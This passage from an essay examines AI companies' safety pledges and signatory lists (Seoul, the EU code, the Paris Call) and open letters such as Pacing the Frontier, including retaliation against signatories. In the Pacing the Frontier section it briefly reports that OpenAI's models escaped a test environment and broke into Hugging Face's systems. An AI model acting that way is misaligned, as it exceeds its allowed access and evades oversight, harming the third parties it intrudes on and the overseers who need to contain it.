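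In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They complained about the delay, the card's lack of detail on external evaluations, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, but acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after its release.

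Whether Google broke its word depends on which sentence of the Seoul text one reads. The companies affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities" and limitations, but they set no date, so publishing a model card late arguably still complies. They agreed to consider results from outside evaluators only "as appropriate", which gives them wide discretion. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google's long silence about the institute seems harder to defend than the late card, because a company could have satisfied that sentence by saying that no government had tested the model.

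The parliamentarians' demands mostly tried to close these gaps. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. If the Seoul text had contained those details, Google would have had much less to argue about.

Google published the first card soon after the criticism and a longer report in late June, but this does not prove that checking changed its conduct. Google had said in May that a fuller report would come later, and it may have intended all along to publish both. Companies can also respond to scrutiny by disputing what their commitments cover. OpenAI said that year that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model".

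### The EU code: a signature with legal consequences

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice get lighter supervision, because the European Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code. Other companies must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the AI Act, for instance by comparing them point by point with the code. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do. According to the Commission, any company that provides a general-purpose model, or may do so in future, can sign. There is no deadline, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

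For the first year, the European Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet implemented everything. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine providers took effect. A company can't avoid the fines by refusing to sign or by withdrawing, since the legal duties apply either way.

A list therefore has to show which parts of a pledge each company signed. The Commission names xAI, which signed only one chapter, in a separate sentence below the main list. If xAI were in the main list, customers would assume it had agreed to the code's requirements on model documentation and copyright.

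Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but not signing means more paperwork and more questions from the regulator. Meta's refusal is public, which is useful to a business deciding whether to build a product on its models.

The Commission lists only signatories that agree to be named. This does little harm to enforcement, but it makes the list less useful to everyone else. A reader who can't find a company on the list doesn't know whether it refused to sign, signed but chose not to be listed, or signed too recently to be included (the Commission warns that some names may not appear immediately). The Commission could remove most of this doubt by publishing the total number of signatories, including the unlisted ones. Listing them all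 would be better still, because the Commission's FAQ promises signatories more trust from "other stakeholders", who can't trust a company more for signing if they don't know it signed.

### How eight names disappeared

The AI Office told companies that it would publish the signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the new duties began (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Kroet (2025) reported that day that 26 companies were among the first to sign. Saved copies of the Commission's page show the list after that date. The totals for 2026 exclude xAI.

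| Date | Companies listed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 26 (Kroet) | First list |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 (European Commission) | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA among the additions |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 (European Commission) | Eight names gone, AI Studio Delta added |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 (European Commission) | None |

The eight missing names are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. They disappeared between mid-April and 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission could begin to impose fines. The Commission gives no reason on its page.

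The eight companies may have withdrawn, as they were free to do, or may have stopped agreeing to a public listing. Some may have closed or merged. The Commission may also have reconsidered who was eligible, since only companies that provide general-purpose models or may do so in future can sign. This last explanation seems most likely, because none of the eight is well known for developing such models and all the large developers stayed on the list. But that is a guess from the names and the timing, and it would be unfair to treat any of the eight as having abandoned a promise.

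An earlier change is just as unclear. The Commission's list included a company called Re-AuditIA when ciplawyer.cn (2025), a Chinese legal website, reposted it in early August 2025. By April 2026 the list had re-inventa but not Re-AuditIA. One company may have changed its name, or one may have left and another joined.

These gaps matter when somebody wants to hold a company to its commitments. Suppose a company signs in August 2025, releases a poorly documented model in March 2026 and withdraws in May. In September a journalist checks the list, doesn't find the company and concludes that it never signed. The journalist could discover the mistake only if somebody had saved an old copy.

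Governments could prevent this with very little work. An organiser needs to record when each company signed, which parts it accepted, and when and why it left (for example, "withdrew", "not eligible" or "changed name"). Companies that leave should stay on the page with an end date. The British page has a dated log but omits the names of the companies it added. The European Commission (2026) does slightly better with a newer code on labelling AI-generated content. Its page has a running total of 266 signatories and the date of the last update, 18 November 2026. The total was about 190 at the end of July, so at least 76 organisations have joined since, but the page doesn't give joining dates or show whether anyone has left.

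### The Paris Call and its absentees

On 9 November 2026 French president Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together to agree the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The developers promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories also agreed to put non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository. That promise would be fairly easy to check, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions.

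BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the first governments to endorse the text, but BetaKit's list doesn't. Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting, so the discrepancy may come from confusing attending with signing.

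Observers often treat a missing name as a refusal. This is plausible for the United States, which didn't sign even though its Treasury secretary attended the meeting. But the United Kingdom also attended and isn't among BetaKit's six countries, and its missing name is hard to see as opposition to independent testing. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute and proposed taking the subject to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The UK may have objected to the wording, or its officials may have needed more time. The text remains open to new signatories.

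Google's absence is also hard to interpret. Google has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, which has more legal force than anything in the Paris Call, so it can't be opposed to safety commitments in general. It may have disliked a particular clause or preferred not to join a text that the US government hadn't signed. The news reports don't include a reason from the company. An outsider can fairly say only that Google could have made these promises in November and hadn't done so when the list came out.

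Meta's record is easier to interpret because it is longer. Meta signed at Seoul, published a framework, publicly refused to sign the EU code on general-purpose models, and then signed the newer EU code on labelling AI-generated content. So its objection to the first code was presumably about the contents, as Kaplan had said, and not about signing EU codes in general. Outsiders can learn little from one absence, but a company's choices across several lists can show which kinds of promise it avoids.

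A company's absence from a list is strongest as evidence when the company had a real chance to sign, the list is complete and up to date, and similar companies signed. For a big developer, the EU code meets the first and last conditions, but the Commission's consent rule makes it harder to be sure the list is complete. Meta's absence is still clear because it refused publicly. If a company stays silent, the fairest course is to ask it, and a published list gives journalists a reason to ask. This pressure is much easier to justify for a company with a communications department than for an individual employee.

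A published list of signatories can also mislead. Mistral signed at Seoul and then signed the Paris Call, so readers of the November news would have counted it among the more cautious developers. But when METR did its count in December 2025, Mistral still hadn't published the framework it had promised at Seoul.

### Good publicity for empty promises

The most common complaint about these lists is that companies get favourable headlines when they sign and nobody makes them do anything afterwards. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents of the Paris Call but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing.

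The complaint about publicity is largely correct. Governments announce signatures with press releases and quotes from executives, but the British government has no similar page listing the companies that missed the Seoul deadline. METR compiled one instead, though it has no power over the companies.

But withholding the names would make this worse. The government would still announce that sixteen leading companies had agreed to safety commitments, and every large developer would get some of the credit, including any that hadn't signed. Critics could no longer ask a particular company what it had done. They could embarrass Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro, whatever that achieved, only because people knew that Google had signed. The publicity is a reason to demand more from the organiser than a list, but it isn't a reason to keep the names secret.

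The Seoul framework promise was better than most because it required a particular document by a particular date. Organisers could build on that by adding a column to the list, with a link to each company's framework or the words "not published". A company that signed for publicity would then have "not published" beside its name until it released a framework. Companies might refuse to sign on those terms, and a government that wants a long list for its summit will be reluctant to lose them. But if a company would sign only when nobody records whether it keeps the promise, its signature probably means little.

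A stronger version of the complaint is that voluntary lists let governments put off legislation. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and a company could hope that would take a long time. But California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework much like the one companies promised at Seoul. Nobody has shown that the promise led to the law, but it didn't prevent it. Developers covered by the law have to publish a framework whether or not they signed at Seoul, so the list of signatories matters much less for them than it did in 2024.

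## What a named person adds to an open letter

An engineer who signs an open letter has usually promised nothing that outsiders could check later, so the name has to be useful in some other way. It can show readers that the signatory knows the subject, that they made a sacrifice by signing, and where their interests lie. It can also show colleagues that someone they work with shares their view. Pacing the Frontier is a good test case because its organisers published more about the signatories than most organisers do.

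### Pacing the Frontier

The statement came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its one request is that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't call for a slowdown now. The stated reason is that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, while competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder.

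The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 867 of them named. Its website showed 1,171 the next day, Notebookcheck later reported more than 1,290, and by 2 August Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave the total as 1,324. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, put the number of companies at nearly a dozen.

Several of the signatories run the research that the statement is about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did his co-founders Chris Olah, Benjamin Mann, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Google DeepMind's signatories included its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and its head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever,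 who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had also signed by the time of Notebookcheck's count.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, but Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment.

The share of the workforce that signed is harder to establish. On the first evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask published an estimate, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in his newsletter, thezvi.

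| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| Total | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

The denominators are unreliable. LinkedIn counts people who name a company on their profile, which can include contractors and former employees, and it misses anyone without a profile. The Google row has a bigger problem because its denominator presumably covers only DeepMind (Google's parent company has nearly 200,000 employees), while signatories from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, also count towards the 199. Dividing by the whole workforce instead lowers Google's share to 0.1% and the total to about 0.5%.

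Neither total is much use for judging opinion among the people who train the most capable models. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement, worried about their jobs or never seen it.

### Expertise in what?

The statement's main factual claim is that AI companies think they are close to automating AI research. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but people who work on the models can. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on the list that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. The same comment from an anonymous Anthropic employee would have some value, but readers couldn't tell whether that employee was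 close enough to the work to know.

Expertise in machine learning is less relevant to the letter's request, which concerns international agreements and how to verify them. The first-day signatories also include recruiters, sales staff and a content producer. Their signatures are evidence of opinion inside the companies, but they provide little evidence of how fast AI research is being automated.

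The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, relied more heavily on credentials in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced the signatories as people who wrote the standard textbooks, winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. A pandemic specialist knows what it would mean to give another risk the same priority as pandemics, but can't say how likely AI is to kill everyone.

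### What it costs to sign

A signature is more convincing if the person had a reason not to give it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made modern AI possible, resigned from Google in spring 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and signed the extinction statement a few weeks later. By contrast, 47% of the first-day signatories to Pacing the Frontier worked for Anthropic, which publicly endorsed the text and whose chief executive signed it, so signing probably carried little risk for them at work. The 62 signatories from Meta had more reason to worry, since Mark Zuckerberg attacked other laboratories' "doom" the same day. One Google employee wrote in a public comment, under their own name, that Google might be making catastrophe more likely by taking part in a race.

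Signing can also become a greater liability over time, because other people can compare the signature with what the signatory later says and does. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the 2023 signatures a credible signal because none of the signatories could later deny having called AI an extinction risk. The commenter added that signatories could still back out or play down what they had done.

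Six weeks after signing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the post within a week of OpenAI releasing GPT-6 Astra, which Pachocki had presumably helped to build. Because he signed by name, anyone can compare the signature, the blog post and the release, and ask him how they fit together.

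### Roon, and what a pseudonym can carry

Readers can make this kind of comparison even when a signatory uses a pseudonym. "Roon", an OpenAI researcher with a large social media following, is 29th on the first-day list, which puts prominent people near the top. Mowshowitz counted Roon among the key signatories from OpenAI, along with the chief scientist and a co-founder.

Roon wrote afterwards, "honestly I signed it as my real name", but the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon". They were probably right that the handle would mean more to readers. Roon's followers can compare the signature with years of posts, and an insincere signature would damage a reputation Roon has spent a long time building. The legal name might have meant nothing to the same readers.

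A handle invented for the occasion has none of this history, so it adds no more than "Anonymous" would. Even an established handle helps only readers who recognise it, and it makes the signatory's qualifications and outside interests harder to look up. Organisers also need to ask signatories before swapping one name for another. In this case the change hid a name that Roon had been willing to publish, and it did no harm, but printing the legal name of someone who had signed under a handle could do a great deal of harm.

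### Interests that readers can see, and some they can't

The Next Web reported two complaints about the signatories' motives. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected established companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Sinofsky's complaint has some force against Amodei, although according to the statement, a company that stops alone merely falls behind.

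Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, replied to such suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He said he had signed the statement because he agreed with it, and that he believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. That may well be true, but someone can sincerely hold a view that also suits their employer.

The same argument took place in 2023 under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the announcement. A commenter reported that the most common criticism elsewhere was that AI companies were trying to capture their regulators, and replied that this made no sense for academics, who were most of the signatories. Somebody else answered that professors have interests too, since a warning about extinction may divert attention from present harms that they contribute to and could do something about. Without the signatories' names and affiliations, neither side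 would have had much evidence. Supporters of Pacing the Frontier can't use the reply about academics, because everyone on that list works for an AI company.

Names are most revealing when the signatory's interest is obvious. Microsoft led the July 2026 letter in favour of open-weights models, and Nvidia was among the 235 companies that Willison counted on it. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run such models, and readers can take that into account. An employee's interests are harder to work out. Many AI researchers own shares in their employer, and a slowdown could reduce the value of those shares or protect it from competitors. Readers can't tell from an entry such as "Member of Technical Staff, Anthropic" whether the signatory owns shares. Medical journals ask authors to declare financial interests, and an organiser could add a similar line to the sign-up form.

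A list of signatories also leaves out the people who influenced the text without signing it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the day after publication that his company had helped shape the wording. Readers who suspect the companies' motives would want to know this, and they couldn't have learned it from the 867 names.

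### Names that colleagues recognise

Some signatories cared more about reaching one another than about persuading the public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A thousand researchers may each privately want a way to slow down, but if each thinks the others don't, nobody will propose one. A Google engineer similarly wrote, in a comment akrolsmir saved, that coordination becomes possible once people at different labs, in both the United States and China, can see that the others agree.

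The signal is stronger because the companies are rivals. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among staff of such bitter competitors was a warning people should pay attention to.

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), said it was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. But the organisers published only the names of sufficiently prominent signatories. They thought the statement would have more authority and be more useful for coordination if every name on it was impressive. Deciding who was prominent enough also took time, on top of checking that signatures were real.

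One supporter complained on LessWrong that this hid ordinary researchers from each other. An academic who had kept quiet about AI risk would benefit most from learning who else at the same university had signed, and was unlikely to collaborate with Hinton or Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. People the supporter had asked to sign were also understandably annoyed when their names did not appear.

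Prominent and lesser-known signatories are both useful because they matter to different readers. A minister with little time looks for Turing Award winners, while a doctoral student wants to know whether nearby colleagues signed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a short list is also easier to check. As a compromise, Pacing the Frontier's organisers put about twenty prominent people on the first screen and everyone else behind a "show more" button. Including everyone this way does little to weaken a letter's authority, since few journalists will count how many signatories are recruiters.

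### What signatories actually believe

In March 2023, Elon Musk signed the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Many people took the signatures as evidence that experts feared human extinction. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, contacted the first hundred signatories to ask why they had signed, and described the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few respondents thought AI was an imminent threat to humanity. Many were more worried about how fast companies were competing with one another, and many didn't expect the pause to happen or to achieve much if it did.

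Struckman and Kupiec heard only from early signatories who were willing to talk, so their findings may not describe the thousands who signed later. The findings are still a good reason not to assume that each signatory agrees with the whole letter. A missing name is just as hard to interpret. One researcher who wanted advanced AI to arrive as late as possible declined to sign, arguing that a limit on large training runs would push laboratories to find more efficient methods.

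People can sign the same one-sentence statement and understand it differently. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement, then explained on his blog that he didn't think AI would cause human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he took to mean that the risk deserved serious attention.

The public comments on Pacing the Frontier show a similar range. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. About 94% of the first-day signatories left no comment, so readers can infer little about their views beyond support for the request.

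This is partly because of how organisers write such texts. Mowshowitz approved of the wording and thought any stronger version would have lost signatures. He pointed out that the statement asks only for preparation, uses "pacing" instead of "pause", and doesn't spell out the worst dangers. People who disagree about those dangers could therefore all sign.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first groups to warn about advanced AI, thought the statement played down the problem. He objected especially to the phrase "address emerging risks", because he suspected the public would think of models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories had in mind AI that could replace humanity. He also called "may need" a weasel phrase, though he accepted that such phrases are usually needed to get signatures. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity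 was deliberate but defended it.

Mowshowitz seems right about this statement, because its request is clear even if its description of the danger isn't. A government official can rely on the signatories to support work on pacing tools, but would be wrong to cite their names as evidence that 1,134 people expect a catastrophe or want a slowdown now. An organiser could show what signatories believe by asking them one or two optional questions, such as whether they would support slowing down today, and publishing the totals. Anonymous signatories could answer too.

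### Celebrities and the Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 signatories at launch, among them Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Prince Harry and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also signed. The Future of Life Institute has since put the total at 134,015.

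An actor's signature has some bearing on the second condition, public support, particularly when people who agree on little else sign the same text, but it is no evidence about whether superintelligence would be safe. The signature also attracts reporters. In 2023 some supporters of the extinction statement wondered why Elon Musk wasn't on the list. One guessed that his name would have doubled the publicity, and another guessed that the organisers hadn't asked him because he was too controversial.

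Celebrities may also misunderstand what they are signing, or at least understand it differently from the scientists who sign with them. In the message accompanying his signature, Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates people, preys on children and serves advertisements, and said this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence. Researchers use the word for a system that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. His complaints may be fair, but a ban on superintelligence in the researchers' sense would leave most of those products on the market.

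### Do names replace argument?

Critics of open letters often say that a list of names is an appeal to authority. In 1931 the book *A Hundred Authors Against Einstein* attacked the theory of relativity, and Einstein is supposed to have replied that if he were wrong, one author would have been enough. The extinction statement is especially open to this criticism because it is one sentence long and contains no argument.

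Names are evidence when a dispute is about who believes what. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* pointed out that critics had dismissed worries about superintelligence for lacking mainstream scientific and public support. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence included five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, which directly answers that claim. The names don't show that the worries are correct, but people who can't assess the technical arguments themselves might reasonably take the worries more seriously after seeing who signed.

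Organisers of open letters collect only supporters, so a letter with fifty eminent names is compatible with five hundred equally eminent people having refused to sign it. Surveys handle this better because they can include people who disagree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports 2,778 responses from researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The rest, whom a letter would have left out, gave a lower probability. But only about 15% of the people invited took part. The published results also don't name them, so a journalist who wants to know why a particular researcher is worried still has to start from a signed letter.

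## Retaliation against signatories, and what protects them

Almost a quarter of Pacing the Frontier's first-day signatories kept their names off the public list. An organiser who allows this is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Signing a letter can bring harm to the person who signs it.
2. Fear of that harm stops well-informed people from signing.
3. Withholding a name prevents the harm, and so removes the fear.
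4. Readers lose less when a name is missing than when the person doesn't sign at all.

There is good evidence that employees who speak up risk retaliation. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases exposed by a named employee, the employee said the company had fired them, forced them out or changed their responsibilities. But exposing a fraud threatens an employer far more than signing a statement of opinion does, so the risk to signatories is probably much lower. At technology companies, the best-documented punishments have been of people who organised letters or talked to outsiders.

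### SpaceX and Amazon

In June 2022, SpaceX employees circulated an internal letter that called Elon Musk's public behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment" and asked the company to distance itself from him. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, soon told staff that the company had fired "a number of employees involved". *SpaceX has reportedly fired the employees behind the letter* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that she justified the firings by saying colleagues had felt bullied into supporting something they didn't believe.

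In January 2024 a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, issued a complaint over eight of the SpaceX firings. The director alleged that SpaceX had interrogated and spied on workers, stopped some from distributing the letter, and threatened to fire people who acted together (Eidelson and Grush 2024, *SpaceX workers who criticized CEO Elon Musk*). Managers had allegedly told staff that the workers were fired because of the letter.

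The letter clearly led to the firings, but it is much less clear that anyone was fired just for signing it. The people SpaceX fired included some who had written it, and Shotwell's word "involved" could cover anything from drafting the letter to adding a name. A promise to hide signatories would have done little to protect the writers, who had to approach colleagues to gather support.

The case ended without a ruling on whether the firings were legal. On 9 February 2026 the NLRB dismissed its own complaint, as Labor Relations Update's *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle* (2026) explains. More than three years after the engineers brought their case, the NLRB had accepted the National Mediation Board's opinion that SpaceX came under the authority of that board, which handles labour relations at railways and airlines. SpaceX also bought xAI, Musk's AI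 company, in February 2026, and it is unclear whether the NLRB would still hear a complaint from xAI's staff.

Amazon's workers did somewhat better. In January 2020 more than 300 of them publicly criticised the company's climate policy under their own names, deliberately breaking its rules on talking to the press. That April Amazon, too, singled out the most active people, firing two of the group's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, for what it called repeated violations of internal policies. The NLRB found merit in their complaint, and in September 2021 Amazon settled and agreed to pay their lost wages.

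### Right to Warn and OpenAI's exit terms

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024) responded to OpenAI's practice of asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

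Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies then signed the letter. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* sets out what they asked of the companies:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
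- to let current and former staff raise concerns about risks in public, as far as confidentiality allows
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. Six of the seven named signatories had left the company they were warning about, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. No current OpenAI employee signed by name. This is about the closest any of these letters comes to showing that fear of retaliation kept people from giving their names, but the group is tiny and its members may have had other reasons.

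Axios reported that OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee. The internal hotline met only part of the request, because the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with regulators and an outside body.

Two years later, at least three of the seven named signatories still worked in the industry. The Pacing the Frontier list includes Nanda as a Google employee and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler as Anthropic employees. Signing a critical letter evidently doesn't shut people out of AI companies for good, though it may well have helped that competitors were hiring and safety researchers were scarce.

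### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that the company began looking for a leaker after the news site The Information published a story about the design of its Astra model a month before the firings. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

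OpenAI's research leaders said that the three safety researchers the company fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also said that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement. They did not say what information the three had mishandled.

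Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they wrote that they were not the source of the leak and that their contact with outsiders was part of their jobs. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated how the company's models had broken into Hugging Face. He said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave in her case was repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman then told the *Journal* that the access itself was not a problem.

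All three had signed Pacing the Frontier by name, and their letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing". But there is very little to suggest that OpenAI fired them for signing. The closest thing to a hint is Korbak's sardonic post that "we should have paced ourselves", quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. His serious explanation, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), is that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models were thinking.

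Other evidence strongly suggests that signing was not a reason for dismissal, because OpenAI had endorsed the statement and some of its own leaders had signed it. Its chief scientist was one of the 394 employees who signed, by the researchers' own count. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and Saachi Jain, who held that title in July, was also on the list.

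The three researchers also claim that their dismissal is frightening the people who remain. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues say they are afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but the fear could be real even if OpenAI had a good reason to fire them. Employees who don't know exactly why OpenAI fired the three will probably avoid doing anything similar, which may include signing the next letter. OpenAI has a reasonable motive for keeping personnel matters private, but its silence makes this problem worse.

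The next critical letter from AI employees will be a rough test of the researchers' claim. In July, 82% of OpenAI's signatories gave their names. A much lower share on a similar letter would support the claim, as would a sharp fall in the total number of signatories.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the dismissals on 29 October and asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns.

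### Subpoenas to critics

Companies can also make signing or organising expensive for people they don't employ. In 2025, while OpenAI was restructuring its business, Elon Musk was suing to stop it from abandoning its non-profit origins. As part of that lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. They included Encode, which later helped organise Pacing the Frontier, and the Midas Project, which had organised an open letter asking OpenAI to be more transparent about the restructuring.

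Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been campaigning for California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Calvin said OpenAI had tried to weaken.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case. He said the company wanted to know who was funding the critics and whether they were working with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk. Kwon's explanation fits Encode better than groups that had taken no part in the lawsuit, and it explains questions about Musk better than a demand for messages about SB 53. All of these groups had criticised OpenAI, but the lawsuit gave the company a legitimate reason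 to ask at least some of its questions, so it is hard to say how far OpenAI meant to punish them.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly, writing that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". Nine months later he signed Pacing the Frontier as an OpenAI employee, so his fear doesn't seem to have come true by then.

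The subpoenas matter to individual signatories because an organiser usually knows who signed anonymously. A company in a lawsuit could ask for those names, and a small non-profit may struggle to pay lawyers to resist. An organiser who has already deleted the names cannot hand them over.

### What the anonymous shares can show

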